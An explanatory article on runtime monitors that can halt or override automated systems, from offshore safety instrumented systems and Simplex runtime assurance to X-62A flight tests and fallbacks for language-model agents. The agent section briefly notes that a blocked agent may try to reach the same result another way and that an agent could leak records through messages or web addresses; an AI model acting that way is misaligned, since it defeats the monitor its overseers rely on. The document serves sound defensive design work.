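# Runtime monitors that can halt AI in time-critical operations

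## Monitors that can stop an automated system

A runtime monitor is a component that watches an automated system in operation and can intervene by shutting it down, correcting a command, or handing control to a simpler system. Oil platforms, railways and aircraft have used such monitors for decades, and engineers now build them for systems that use machine learning.

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes a simple case, a pressurised tank, taken from a guideline of the Norwegian offshore industry. The plant's ordinary control system keeps the pressure in its working range. A separate pressure transmitter on the tank sends readings to a logic solver, a controller reserved for safety functions. If a reading exceeds a fixed limit, which engineers call "high high", the logic solver switches off the signal to a small electrically operated valve without needing approval from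 the control room. That valve then changes position, which closes a large shutdown valve.

Closing the valve is a trip, which is any intervention where a monitor stops, replaces or overrides the system's action. The dangerous pressure is a demand, a situation in which the monitor should trip. Whether a demand exists depends on the state of the tank, not on the transmitter's reading. A safety system can therefore fail in two ways, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. It can stay idle on a demand, which is a missed demand, or act without one, which is a false trip. Engineers also call a false trip a spurious or nuisance trip.

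| | The monitor trips | The monitor does not trip |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | Correct trip: the pressure is dangerous and the valve closes | Missed demand: the pressure is dangerous and the valve stays open |
| **No demand** | False trip: the pressure is normal, but a faulty transmitter reads high and the valve closes | Normal operation: the pressure is normal and the valve stays open |

A monitor can trip falsely even when none of its parts is broken. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of a fire detector that responds to reflected sunlight and another that responds to a welder's torch, which produces a real flame but not a fire that needs putting out.

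An automatic safeguard can fail to act when needed because operators have disabled it, as happened at a reactor in Pasadena, Texas, in May 2018. *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes the accident. Operators were restarting the reactor after maintenance. While looking for the cause of a delay, they disabled a function that would have fully opened a coolant valve at the high-high pressure limit. When the pressure reached that limit, the coolant valve did not respond. A mechanical relief valve then opened and released flammable ethylene through a horizontal pipe into an area where contractors were working. Welding probably ignited it, and 23 people were injured. The CSB identified 17 safety issues, including the disabled function.

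### Safety instrumented systems

The tank's transmitter, logic solver and valves make up a safety instrumented system. This is separate equipment that brings an industrial process to a safe state, meaning one in which the process can remain without causing the harm the system guards against. Such systems come from the older of two engineering traditions relevant to monitors for AI.

The process industry's standards grew out of concern about using computers for safety. According to Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, refineries had long used computers for routine control, but doubts about reliability had kept them out of direct safety roles until shortly before that date. Refineries relied on relief valves and electrical relays for protection. A computer could check its own critical parts far more often than a technician could, and it could apply more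 sophisticated rules. But it could also fail in more ways than anyone could list, and no test programme could cover every combination of inputs.

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), written while the international standard was still a draft, reports early problems with badly planned installations, inadequate safety requirements and documents that did not match the plant. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator for which Brazendale worked, had issued a booklet on the subject in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987. It also analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. In 60% of them the fault was present before the system entered service, and the most common root cause seemed to be a wrong or incomplete specification. Brazendale warned that the sample was too small for statistical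 significance, though studies of software had similar findings.

Testing a system against its specification will not reveal errors in the specification itself. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) therefore wrote IEC 61508, a standard that covers the whole life of a safety system, from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning. By May 2002 it had replaced the British guidelines as the basis for design, according to Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002). The process industries have their own version, IEC 61511, published in 2003 with a second edition in 2016.

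Both standards grade each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that faces no more than about one demand a year, the level depends on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails to act when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands missed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
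| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the consolidated text of IEC 61511, does not apply to functions below SIL 1 and does not allow claims better than SIL 4. Lundteigen notes that process plants mostly use SIL 1 and SIL 2 because they combine several independent protections. Railway signalling needs SIL 4 because the signalling system alone determines when a train may go. For functions that are needed more often or run continuously, the standards use the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

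If a monitor faces D demands a year, it fails to prevent harm roughly D × PFD times a year. Suppose the control system lets the pressure run away once in ten years, the lowest rate that the 1995 draft let designers assume for a control system not built to the standard. A monitor with a PFD of 0.005, in the middle of the SIL 2 range, would then fail to stop 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 of these events a year, or one in 2,000 years.

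That calculation excludes false trips, so a high integrity level means only that a system is unlikely to miss a demand. A shutdown valve stuck permanently closed would never miss a demand, but it would also stop the plant. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that IEC 61508 classes false trips as "safe failures", on the assumption that they leave the equipment in a safe state. IEC 61511 requires designers to estimate how often false trips will happen and to consider the figure, but does not specify how.

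### Runtime assurance

The second tradition began with the problem of how to change the software of a system that people are afraid to stop. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a better way to run a process. The line manager refused to adopt it because the last change to the control program had brought the whole process down.

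Critical systems usually protected against computer failure by running copies of the same program on several machines and following the majority. If engineers upgraded only a minority of the copies, the old version always won the vote and the upgrade had no effect, but if they upgraded a majority and the new version had a bug, the system failed. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox and addressed it with the Simplex architecture, in which a trusted controller is ready to take over from a new, unproven one.

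Lui Sha later described the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two programs that sort a list, one slow and one fast. Engineers have proved the slow program correct, but nobody has managed to verify the fast one. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that even a person could take the fast program's place.

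The Boeing 777's flight controls are based on the same idea. The normal controller is a complex program written for that aircraft, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which by Sha's account had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Engineers now call this family of designs runtime assurance. A simple, verified monitor and fallback limit the behaviour of a complex, unverified controller, with the fallback taking over when the monitor trips. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write that the monitor must keep the system within its safety limits and, subject to that, change the controller's commands as little as possible. The second requirement makes avoiding unnecessary intervention part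 of the monitor's task, which a safety integrity level does not do.

This method suits AI because the proof of safety need not refer to the controller's inner workings, so engineers can replace a neural network with a larger one without verifying the monitor again. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, carried out such proofs at NASA for drones whose main controller they treated as a black box. Both NASA and the standards body ASTM have published guidance on the method. The guarantee holds only if the monitor detects trouble early enough for the fallback to correct it, so the proof must account for the time between checks. Hobbs and colleagues add that a proof applies to a mathematical model of the system and no longer holds if the real system differs too much from that model.

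### Alarms, logs, tests and training

Several other safety measures resemble a halting monitor but work differently. One is an alarm, which tells a person that something needs a response. On the tank, an alarm limit labelled "high" sits below the "high high" limit, so that an operator has a chance to act before the trip. This works only if the operator can use the warning. According to the CSB, two operators at a Texaco refinery in 1994 had to deal with 275 alarms in under 11 minutes before an explosion. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 and could not respond to the cockpit warnings or his instructor's radio calls. An automatic monitor pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

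A log that engineers review afterwards may help them prevent the next accident, but it comes too late for the one it records.

Testing before deployment happens early enough, but it covers only the situations testers thought of or had time for. Commercial aircraft must be shown to be safe against any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

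Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two routes to safety in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards. Developers can alter the training objective so that the controller avoids risk, or they can place a runtime monitor, often called a shield, around the controller while it learns. Altering the objective changes what the controller tends to do, but on its own it provides no separate mechanism to stop a bad action that the controller still chooses.

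A controller with a monitor still needs testing and training. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it. One reason, as the earlier calculation shows, is that a monitor lets through more events when the controller creates more demands. A monitor that misses one demand in 200 lets through about one event every 2,000 years if demands come once a decade. If a badly trained controller creates 200 demands a day, the same monitor lets through about one event every day.

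### The AI systems under monitoring

Learned controllers that steer vehicles such as drones and cars are the most similar to the systems described so far, because their hazards are physical and engineers can often write the limits as distances and speeds. In one of the NASA examples, one drone follows another, and the monitor switches to braking when the gap becomes too small for their speeds.

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making purchases, and carries them out through software. Sha's sorting example shows that runtime assurance can work for pure software, though it relies on a quick, exact and complete check that a list is in order. But whether an agent should delete a particular folder may depend on what its user meant, so the people who build a monitor for it may disagree about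 what counts as a demand.

Advisory systems recommend, for example, a diagnosis or a military target, and a person decides. A monitor can withhold the recommendation or block the action that the person then orders. Sha cites a precedent for blocking the person's action, the pump with which a hospital patient gives himself painkillers after surgery. The patient is a component that nobody can verify, so the pump has to remain safe even when he asks for too much.

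### Too eager or too reluctant

All these monitors are difficult to make sensitive enough to protect people without crippling the operation. If a monitor trips too easily, the people responsible for the operation will want it removed.

Suppose the tank has three transmitters and any one of them can close the valve. A single dead transmitter no longer causes a missed demand, but a false high reading from any of the three now stops the plant. Lundteigen and Rausand conclude that, in arrangements of this kind, more protection against missed demands brings more false trips. Fail-safe design has a similar effect. If a spring closes the shutdown valve whenever the power fails, the valve will close as intended in an emergency, but a power fault during normal operation will also stop production unnecessarily.

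False trips cause problems besides lost output. Lundteigen and Rausand list strain on equipment, the added hazards of restarting, and a loss of confidence in the safety system. A false trip can also cause an accident, as when an airbag inflates without a collision and the driver loses control of the car.

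## Safe states and fallbacks after a trip

When a monitor trips, a fallback has to take over, which may be a shutdown, a backup controller, a restricted mode or a person. On the pressurised tank, it is a closed valve, which stays closed without anyone's help. If every system had a fallback like that, designers could set the monitor to trip in every uncertain case. They would lose some output to false trips but would not hurt anyone.

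### The argument that stopping is always safe

IEC 61508 seems to support this reasoning, since its current second edition classes false trips as "safe failures". A third edition should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

According to a note in the technical report ISO/TR 12489, a failure is safe "only with regard to a given safety function". The IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, reproduces the note in its entry *Safe Failure*. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a production separator, a vessel that splits the flow from an oil well into oil, gas and water. If its outlet valve closes by mistake, the closure can create a hazard because the well may still be feeding the vessel.

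Stopping is always safe only if the stopped state is harmless, the system can reach it in time, and nothing else depends on the system running. Oil and gas facilities usually come close to meeting these conditions. Lundteigen gives shutdown as their typical safe state because many hazards there escalate quickly if the process continues, though restarting a facility also creates hazards.

Shutting down a nuclear reactor completely can be dangerous because the fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction ends, so Lundteigen gives the safe state as keeping the cooling water running. Some chemical plants also have to keep operating until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could let it run out of control. These systems cannot rely on the simplest fail-safe designs, such as a spring that closes a valve when the power fails, because a spring cannot run a cooling pump for days.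 Lundteigen says designers must provide extra power supplies or other energy sources where a device cannot reach its safe state unaided.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its safe state is to keep flying to the nearest suitable airport. Whatever takes over after a trip has to be able to fly it there.

An airbag has no state that is safe in all conditions. It should inflate in a crash, but inflating without one can cause an accident. Lundteigen's rule for such cases is to choose the state that is safe in the most critical operating mode. For an airbag that mode is a crash, so the safe state is inflated, even though the risk of inflating at the wrong moment remains.

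For an interceptor system, which fires missiles at incoming missiles, blocking the launch whenever there is doubt is safe in some situations but not in others. If the monitor wrongly blocks a launch during an attack on a ship, the launcher stops at once and is harmless, but the crew depended on it and the ship may be hit. On a quiet day with airliners nearby, blocking a mistaken launch could prevent a disaster without endangering the ship.

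In some systems, a monitor should not trip when its own information is unreliable. Designers can make the tank's valve close if the transmitter signal is lost. But the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which pulled the unconscious student pilot out of his dive, must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, according to the requirements listed by Hobbs and colleagues. With faulty navigation data, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It must also stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb would be dangerous.

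### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture deals with systems that have to keep operating after a trip. It contains a primary controller that may be unverified, a backup controller, a monitor and decision logic that chooses between the two controllers. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, these parts repeat the following steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
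2. The monitor predicts the system's condition one step later if it carries out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the system within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the decision logic passes the command on. If not, it sends the backup controller's command instead.

If the system starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, it will always remain in such a state, however bad the primary controller's proposals are. This is because every command that passes the check leads to another such state, as does every command from the backup. The proof assumes that the monitor's predictions are accurate.

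The check in step 3 depends on the difference between the constraint set and the safe set. The constraint set contains every condition in which the system is currently within its limits. The safe set is the part of the constraint set from which the fallback can keep the system within those limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time.

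If the fallback is to brake as hard as possible, the boundary of the safe set follows from the formula for braking distance, which Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use for a small ground robot. A vehicle moving at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and with 8 m/s² of braking, the car needs d = 400 / 16 = 25 metres to stop. The monitor must trip at least 25 metres from the wall, and every tenth of a second of delay adds 2 metres to that distance. If the monitor tripped only when the car was 10 metres away, the car would still be in the constraint set at that moment but would hit the wall at about 15 m/s.

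The trip point changes with the speed and with the grip of the road:

| Speed | Trip distance with 8 m/s² of braking | Trip distance with 4 m/s² of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

A designer who does not know how slippery the road will be has to choose how strong the monitor assumes the braking will be. If it assumes weak braking, then at 20 m/s it trips 50 metres from the wall. On a dry road that is 25 metres too early, and the driver may have been about to brake anyway. If it assumes strong braking and the road is slippery, it trips at 25 metres and the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s.

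The safe set also depends on the fallback. If the car could steer around the wall as well as brake, it could safely get closer, and the monitor would need to intervene less often. A better fallback can therefore reduce false trips without making missed demands more likely.

### Finding the safe set

For the car, one formula describes the whole safe set. Engineers can sometimes describe the safe set of other systems before operation, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the methods scale badly to complex systems and often produce a set much smaller than the true one. The monitor then trips in conditions that are safe.

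The alternative is to simulate the fallback during operation. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path that the F-16 would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. It trips when that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain. This method simulates only one path at a time, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go.

The simulated path has to end in a state where the system can safely remain. A car can stop, though stopping in a lane of traffic may create another hazard. An aeroplane can circle clear of obstacles, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that stays away from its neighbours. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a group of fast aircraft could fly in circles that do not cross, giving people time to step in.

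Mehmood and colleagues also show how to manage without a verified backup controller. For each command the primary controller proposes, the backup controller works out a plan that begins with that command and ends in a state the system can maintain. The decision logic accepts the command only if the whole plan passes its check, and then stores the plan. If the next plan fails or takes too long to check, the system follows the stored one. In their simulation, neural networks controlled 15 F-16s that had to cross a circle at the same time. Two aircraft collided without the monitor, but with it all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

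Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can satisfy the safety proof by rejecting every new plan. They therefore prove a second property, transparency, which means that the monitor never intervenes if all the primary controller's commands are recoverable, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision logic accepts every safe plan. Real components will not fully meet these conditions, and each shortfall can cause a false trip.

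### Switching, blending and returning control

Simplex switches from one controller to the other in a single step, which is simple to verify but can be rough. Hobbs and colleagues mention wear on moving parts, interruptions to other equipment, and the discomfort of riding in a car whose monitor can only brake at full force.

A smoother method lets the monitor adjust the command. It calculates which commands are safe and picks the one closest to what the primary controller asked for. In a simple version, if h is the margin between the system and the edge of the safe set, the monitor allows only commands for which

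rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate falls to zero at the edge. A car approaching a wall would find its acceleration limited at first and would brake only later. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on this problem, the smoother one kept slightly further from the edge. It also needs more computation.

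A third option is blending, in which the system carries out a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. The average can be dangerous even when both commands are safe. For example, if one controller swerves left around an obstacle and the other swerves right, an equal weighting steers straight at it. A blending monitor therefore has to give the backup full control by the time the system reaches the edge of the safe set.

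Designers must also decide when the primary controller gets control back. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the condition that caused the trip clears. In the car example, brief braking would bring the car just inside the safe set, the primary controller would accelerate again, and the monitor would trip again. A latched monitor keeps the fallback in control until the system meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS continues its recovery until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground, while other systems wait for a person to reset them.

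According to Phan and colleagues, the backup controller in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. This prevents repeated switching, but the system may never finish its task. They propose returning control to the primary controller only under a stricter condition than the one for removing it. Either the system must be well inside the safe set, or a simulation must show that the primary controller would not cause another trip in the near future. The primary controller is a neural network that keeps learning while the backup is in charge, and it is penalized for each proposed action that would have caused a trip.

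### Graded responses

A monitor can also match its response to the severity of the problem, as Lundteigen describes for offshore platforms. The mildest response, a process shutdown, closes valves and stops rotating machinery in the affected equipment but leaves the electricity on. An emergency shutdown acts on the whole platform and can stop the main generators, start the emergency generator and disconnect non-essential equipment. At the highest level, people gather and prepare to evacuate, and the system eventually cuts the battery supplies so that no electrical equipment can ignite escaping gas. Each level also triggers the levels below it.

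Grading the response makes a false trip at the lower levels less disruptive, so designers can make those levels more sensitive. But it also requires the monitor to assess how serious the problem is, and too mild a response to a gas leak on a platform may delay necessary action.

In systems with several fallbacks, the right response to one danger can make another worse. An aircraft flying low might dive to avoid a second aircraft and hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe two solutions. The first is a single monitor that handles all the dangers together, which performs better but costs more and takes longer to develop. The second keeps the monitors separate and deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. This is easier to verify, but the aircraft may enter forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground.

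### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. Its monitor combines an automatic fallback with a human one. According to the aviation publication The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board.

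The safety trips date from the late 1990s, and the school left them unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for machine-learning controllers in 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because things still seem to be going wrong before they slowly improve. He said the trips protected the aircraft so well that every test flight with the "completely unproven" AI controllers counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

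In 2023 the AI-flown X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could disconnect the AI themselves but never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the AI controllers but weaker evidence about the fallback, because it does not show how well a takeover would go. Kohler does not report how many automatic trips occurred.

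A safety trip ends the experiment. Researchers later used the same aircraft to test Guardrails, a blending monitor meant to let an aircraft operate right at its limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 that covered 14 planned test scenarios.

The fallback in these flights was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without making it climb or descend. Guardrails simulated this turn from the aircraft's current condition and found the smallest safety margin along the way, h. It then calculated a weight, λ, and blended the commands:

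λ = e^(−βh) while h is positive, and λ = 1 otherwise

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The number β sets how early the backup begins to affect the command. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Suppose the pilot rolls towards a boundary at 40 degrees per second while the backup commands 20 degrees per second the other way. If λ is 0.75, the blended command is 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 20 = −5 degrees per second, a gentle roll away from the boundary.

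The researchers set limits on altitude and g-force, along with a geofence (a virtual boundary around a block of airspace), and the pilot tried to break them. In one test the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to cross the upper limit and then the lower one. It stayed within both, and the pilot kept at least partial control throughout. In a geofence test the pilot commanded aggressive rolls towards the boundary for about 25 seconds. During that time λ was close to 1 and the aircraft kept flying alongside the boundary.

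Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, but the flights also exposed weaknesses. The g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced those limits only by capping the command, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than modeled. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup would have reduced this, but the researchers chose to leave the pilot more authority. Guardrails also intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, restricting the pilot earlier than necessary. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which Guardrails could not prevent because it did not control airspeed.

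A human pilot supplied the commands in these flights, although Singletary and colleagues intend Guardrails to supervise AI as well. The blending formula does not depend on who is flying, and a pilot who deliberately tries to violate the limits is a demanding test. But an AI controller might change its commands faster than a person can, or respond differently when the aircraft stops following them. The flights also focused on attempts to violate the limits, so they provide little evidence of how often Guardrails would interfere with an ordinary mission.

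### Fallbacks for software agents

Whoever builds a monitor for a language-model agent has to decide what happens after a trip, as they would for a car or an aircraft. The main options are to pause the agent, restrict it to reading, undo its work or hand the task to a person. A company would face this choice if, for example, its agent tripped the monitor while moving customer records from an old database to a new one.

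Pausing an AI agent is the closest equivalent to a shutdown. If an agent moving records between databases has only drafted a plan, a pause is harmless. If it has deleted a record from the old database but not yet written it to the new one, a pause leaves the record missing. If it has taken the old database offline, a pause keeps customers waiting. Engineers can reduce the risk of missing records with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. The monitor can then stop the agent between transactions or cancel the one in progress.

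In read-only mode, the agent can inspect the databases but not change them. This is a graded response, since the agent can still help find out what went wrong. The restriction has to cover outgoing messages as well as edits, because an agent that can read customer records and contact the outside world can leak those records. Even a request to open a web page can carry data in the address.

Rollback restores databases from a saved copy. Unlike the other options, which only stop further damage, it can repair damage already done. It cannot recall an email or reliably reverse a payment, and it may erase changes that other people have made since the copy was saved.

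A handover gives the task to a person. The X-62A's safety pilot is already watching from the cockpit when a trip occurs, but an engineer alerted about a database may first have to read a long log. The agent therefore needs to be paused or in read-only mode until the engineer is ready, much as the X-62A stabilises itself before the pilot takes over.

The idea of a safe set also applies to AI agents. A deleted record is recoverable only if a working backup exists. A confidential file sent to a stranger can't be recovered, so a monitor that reviews the action afterwards is like one that trips when the car is already too close to the wall. A monitor could adapt the stored plan of Mehmood and colleagues and block any risky step until it has confirmed a way to recover, for example by test-restoring the backup. The assurance would be weaker than for an aircraft, because their proof requires a model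 of how the system will respond to each command, and nobody has such a model of the people and other programs that an agent deals with.

Blending does not carry over directly to an agent's commands, because there is no average between deleting a file and keeping it. A monitor can sometimes substitute a milder command, such as moving the file to a folder where someone can recover it. The choice between latched and unlatched trips matters more. If the monitor blocks one command and lets the agent carry on, the agent may try to get the same result another way. A latched trip prevents this, but an agent that trips at midnight may then do nothing until someone resets it in the morning.

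## How often monitors trip without cause

Whether people will tolerate a monitor depends partly on its false-trip rate, the average number of times it trips without cause per unit of time in service. Users may reasonably accept a trip that leaves a software agent idle until morning if it prevents real harm, but few would accept a false trip every night.

Lundteigen and Rausand model false trips as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently of each other and at a constant average rate. If the rate is r, the expected number of false trips in time t is rt, and the probability of none is e^(−rt). A monitor with a rate of 0.1 a year averages one false trip per decade, and the chance of at least one in any decade is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

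### Where false trips come from

The most obvious source of false trips is a failed component. A badly calibrated pressure transmitter may read above the limit when the true pressure is below it, or a shutdown valve may close because hydraulic fluid has leaked from the mechanism that holds it open.

A monitor can also respond to a harmless event as if it were a demand, as the fire detector did with reflected sunlight. In *Fire and Gas Detection Systems*, Lundteigen (2026) gives the example of water vapour in an optical smoke detector, which scatters the light much as smoke would. Flame detectors are now less sensitive to sunlight, and her comparison lists both the ultraviolet and infrared types as unaffected by it.

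In other cases, such as the welder's torch, the monitor detects what it was built to detect, but there is no danger. Lundteigen and Rausand call this a "real, but unintended" demand, although the trip is still false. A more reliable detector of the same type would not prevent these trips, because the detector is already working properly, but a different type might. For example, ultraviolet flame detectors respond to welding and infrared ones do not.

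Engineers design some monitors to trip when they detect their own faults. A transmitter normally sends a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a reading outside that range indicates a fault. Suppose a plant has four transmitters and two must report high pressure to cause a trip. If three have known faults, the fourth cannot cause a trip alone, so the plant has lost its protection. Exercise solutions from NTNU, a Norwegian university, argue that it may then be too risky to keep operating, so the logic solver should shut the plant down. This is a false trip because the pressure is normal, even though engineers designed the system to respond this way.

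The total false-trip rate is the sum of the rates from every source in the sensors, the logic solver and the valves.

### Operation, trip and shutdown

A single false reading does not always stop a plant. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, therefore separate three events that people often confuse:

- A *spurious operation* is the activation of one element, such as a transmitter, without a demand.
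- A *spurious trip* occurs when enough elements activate for the system to carry out its safety function without a demand.
- A *spurious shutdown* is a partial or full stop of the process without a demand.

In the plant with four transmitters, one false high reading is a spurious operation. A second false reading at the same time causes a spurious trip. If the trip closes a valve and production stops, the plant has also had a spurious shutdown. If the transmitters only sounded an alarm, the operators might deal with the false readings without stopping production.

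Sources define spurious trips differently. Guidance from ISA, an American automation society, counts unintended process shutdowns, while the Norwegian PDS method, widely used to calculate the reliability of safety systems, also counts the activation of a single element. Two plants with identical equipment could therefore report very different rates.

### Why redundancy can increase false trips

Suppose a pipeline has two shutdown valves, one after the other, that both stay open in normal operation. In an emergency, either valve can stop the flow, so the protection fails only if both fail to close. But either valve can also interrupt production by closing at the wrong time. Reliability engineers would say the valves are in parallel for stopping the flow, because one working valve is enough, and in series for maintaining it, because both must stay open.

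If each valve fails to close on one demand in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in 10,000. If each valve closes by mistake 0.1 times a year, the pipeline has 0.2 false closures a year. Adding the second valve therefore makes a missed demand 100 times less likely but doubles the number of false closures.

Transmitters give designers more choice because the logic solver can require several to agree before a trip, which is called voting. Each voting transmitter with its own signal is a channel. If k out of n channels must agree, the system can still respond to a demand when n − k channels are dead, and avoid a false trip when k − 1 channels wrongly signal danger. For example, one-out-of-three voting tolerates two dead channels but no false signals, while two-out-of-three voting tolerates one dead channel and one false signal.

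### Formulas for the false-trip rate

Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives formulas for the common arrangements. They use three quantities:

- λ is the rate at which one channel wrongly signals danger.
- β is the fraction of those false signals that have a common cause and affect all the channels together.
- T is the average time needed to repair a channel.

| Channels that must agree | False-trip rate |
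|---|---|
| One out of one | λ |
| One out of two | 2λ |
| Two out of two | 2(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ |
| Two out of three | 6(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ |

The two-out-of-three formula has one term for each way that two channels can be wrong at once. Any of the three can fail first, independently of the others, at a combined rate of 3(1 − β)λ. While technicians repair it, either of the other two may fail, with a probability of about 2(1 − β)λT. Multiplying these gives the first term. The second term, βλ, is the rate of common-cause failures, which doesn't depend on repair time because these failures produce all the necessary votes at once.

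The one-out-of-two formula slightly overstates the rate, because a common-cause failure of both channels causes one trip, not two. Lundteigen and Rausand correct it to (2 − β)λ. Engineers have found more serious errors in published formulas. According to Ye, the ISA guidance gets two-out-of-four voting wrong. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen, 2016) develops new formulas because of weaknesses in the existing ones.

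Suppose each channel gives 0.1 false signals a year, repairs take 72 hours (0.0082 years), and 5% of false signals have a common cause. For two-out-of-three voting, the independent part is

6 × 0.95² × 0.1² × 0.0082 = 0.00044 a year

and the common-cause part is

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 a year

The table below gives the results for all four arrangements. For comparison, the last column shows the probability of failure on demand when each channel develops one hidden dangerous failure per million hours and is tested once a year. Those probabilities come from Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, except the one for two-out-of-two voting, which follows from Ye's formulas.

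| Channels that must agree | False trips a year | Average time between false trips | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 0.1 | 10 years | 0.0044 |
| One out of two | 0.2 | 5 years | 0.00024 |
| Two out of two | 0.0051 | 194 years | 0.0088 |
| Two out of three | 0.0054 | 184 years | 0.00029 |

Two-out-of-three voting has almost as few false trips as two-out-of-two and misses almost as few demands as one-out-of-two. The price is a third channel.

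The two-out-of-three arrangement trips falsely once every 184 years on average, and common-cause failures account for 92% of these trips. Halving the common-cause fraction would increase the average interval to 337 years, and eliminating common-cause failures would increase it to about 2,000. Halving the repair time would increase it only to 191 years.

Designers can also require more votes for more disruptive actions. Lundteigen describes a Norwegian offshore guideline under which two gas detectors in an area with at least three must agree to confirm a leak, but six must agree before the system drenches the area with water.

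Voting among sensors doesn't prevent false trips that start elsewhere. NTNU's solutions include a pressure protection system with four transmitters, two of which must agree, a single logic solver and two valves in one pipeline. The system has about 0.23 false trips a year, or about one every four years. The valves cause 76% of them, the logic solver 23%, nearly all from detected faults, and the transmitters about 1%. By the solutions' own figures, common-cause failures account for almost all false trips only among the transmitters, although the solutions attribute almost the entire total to them.

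Reducing the valves' share of false trips is difficult. If both valves had to close to stop the flow, the system would probably fail too often when a shutdown was needed. NTNU's solutions reject two-out-of-three voting for valves because it adds cost, weight and complexity. They suggest looking for early signs of wear and choosing valves that rarely close without cause or fail to close when needed.

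### How large is the common-cause share?

A common-cause failure needs both a root cause, which explains why a component fails, and what Lundteigen calls a coupling factor, which explains why several fail together. If a technician calibrates all three transmitters with the same faulty procedure, the procedure is the root cause and the shared maintenance is the coupling factor. Other coupling factors include identical models, the same software and the same surroundings.

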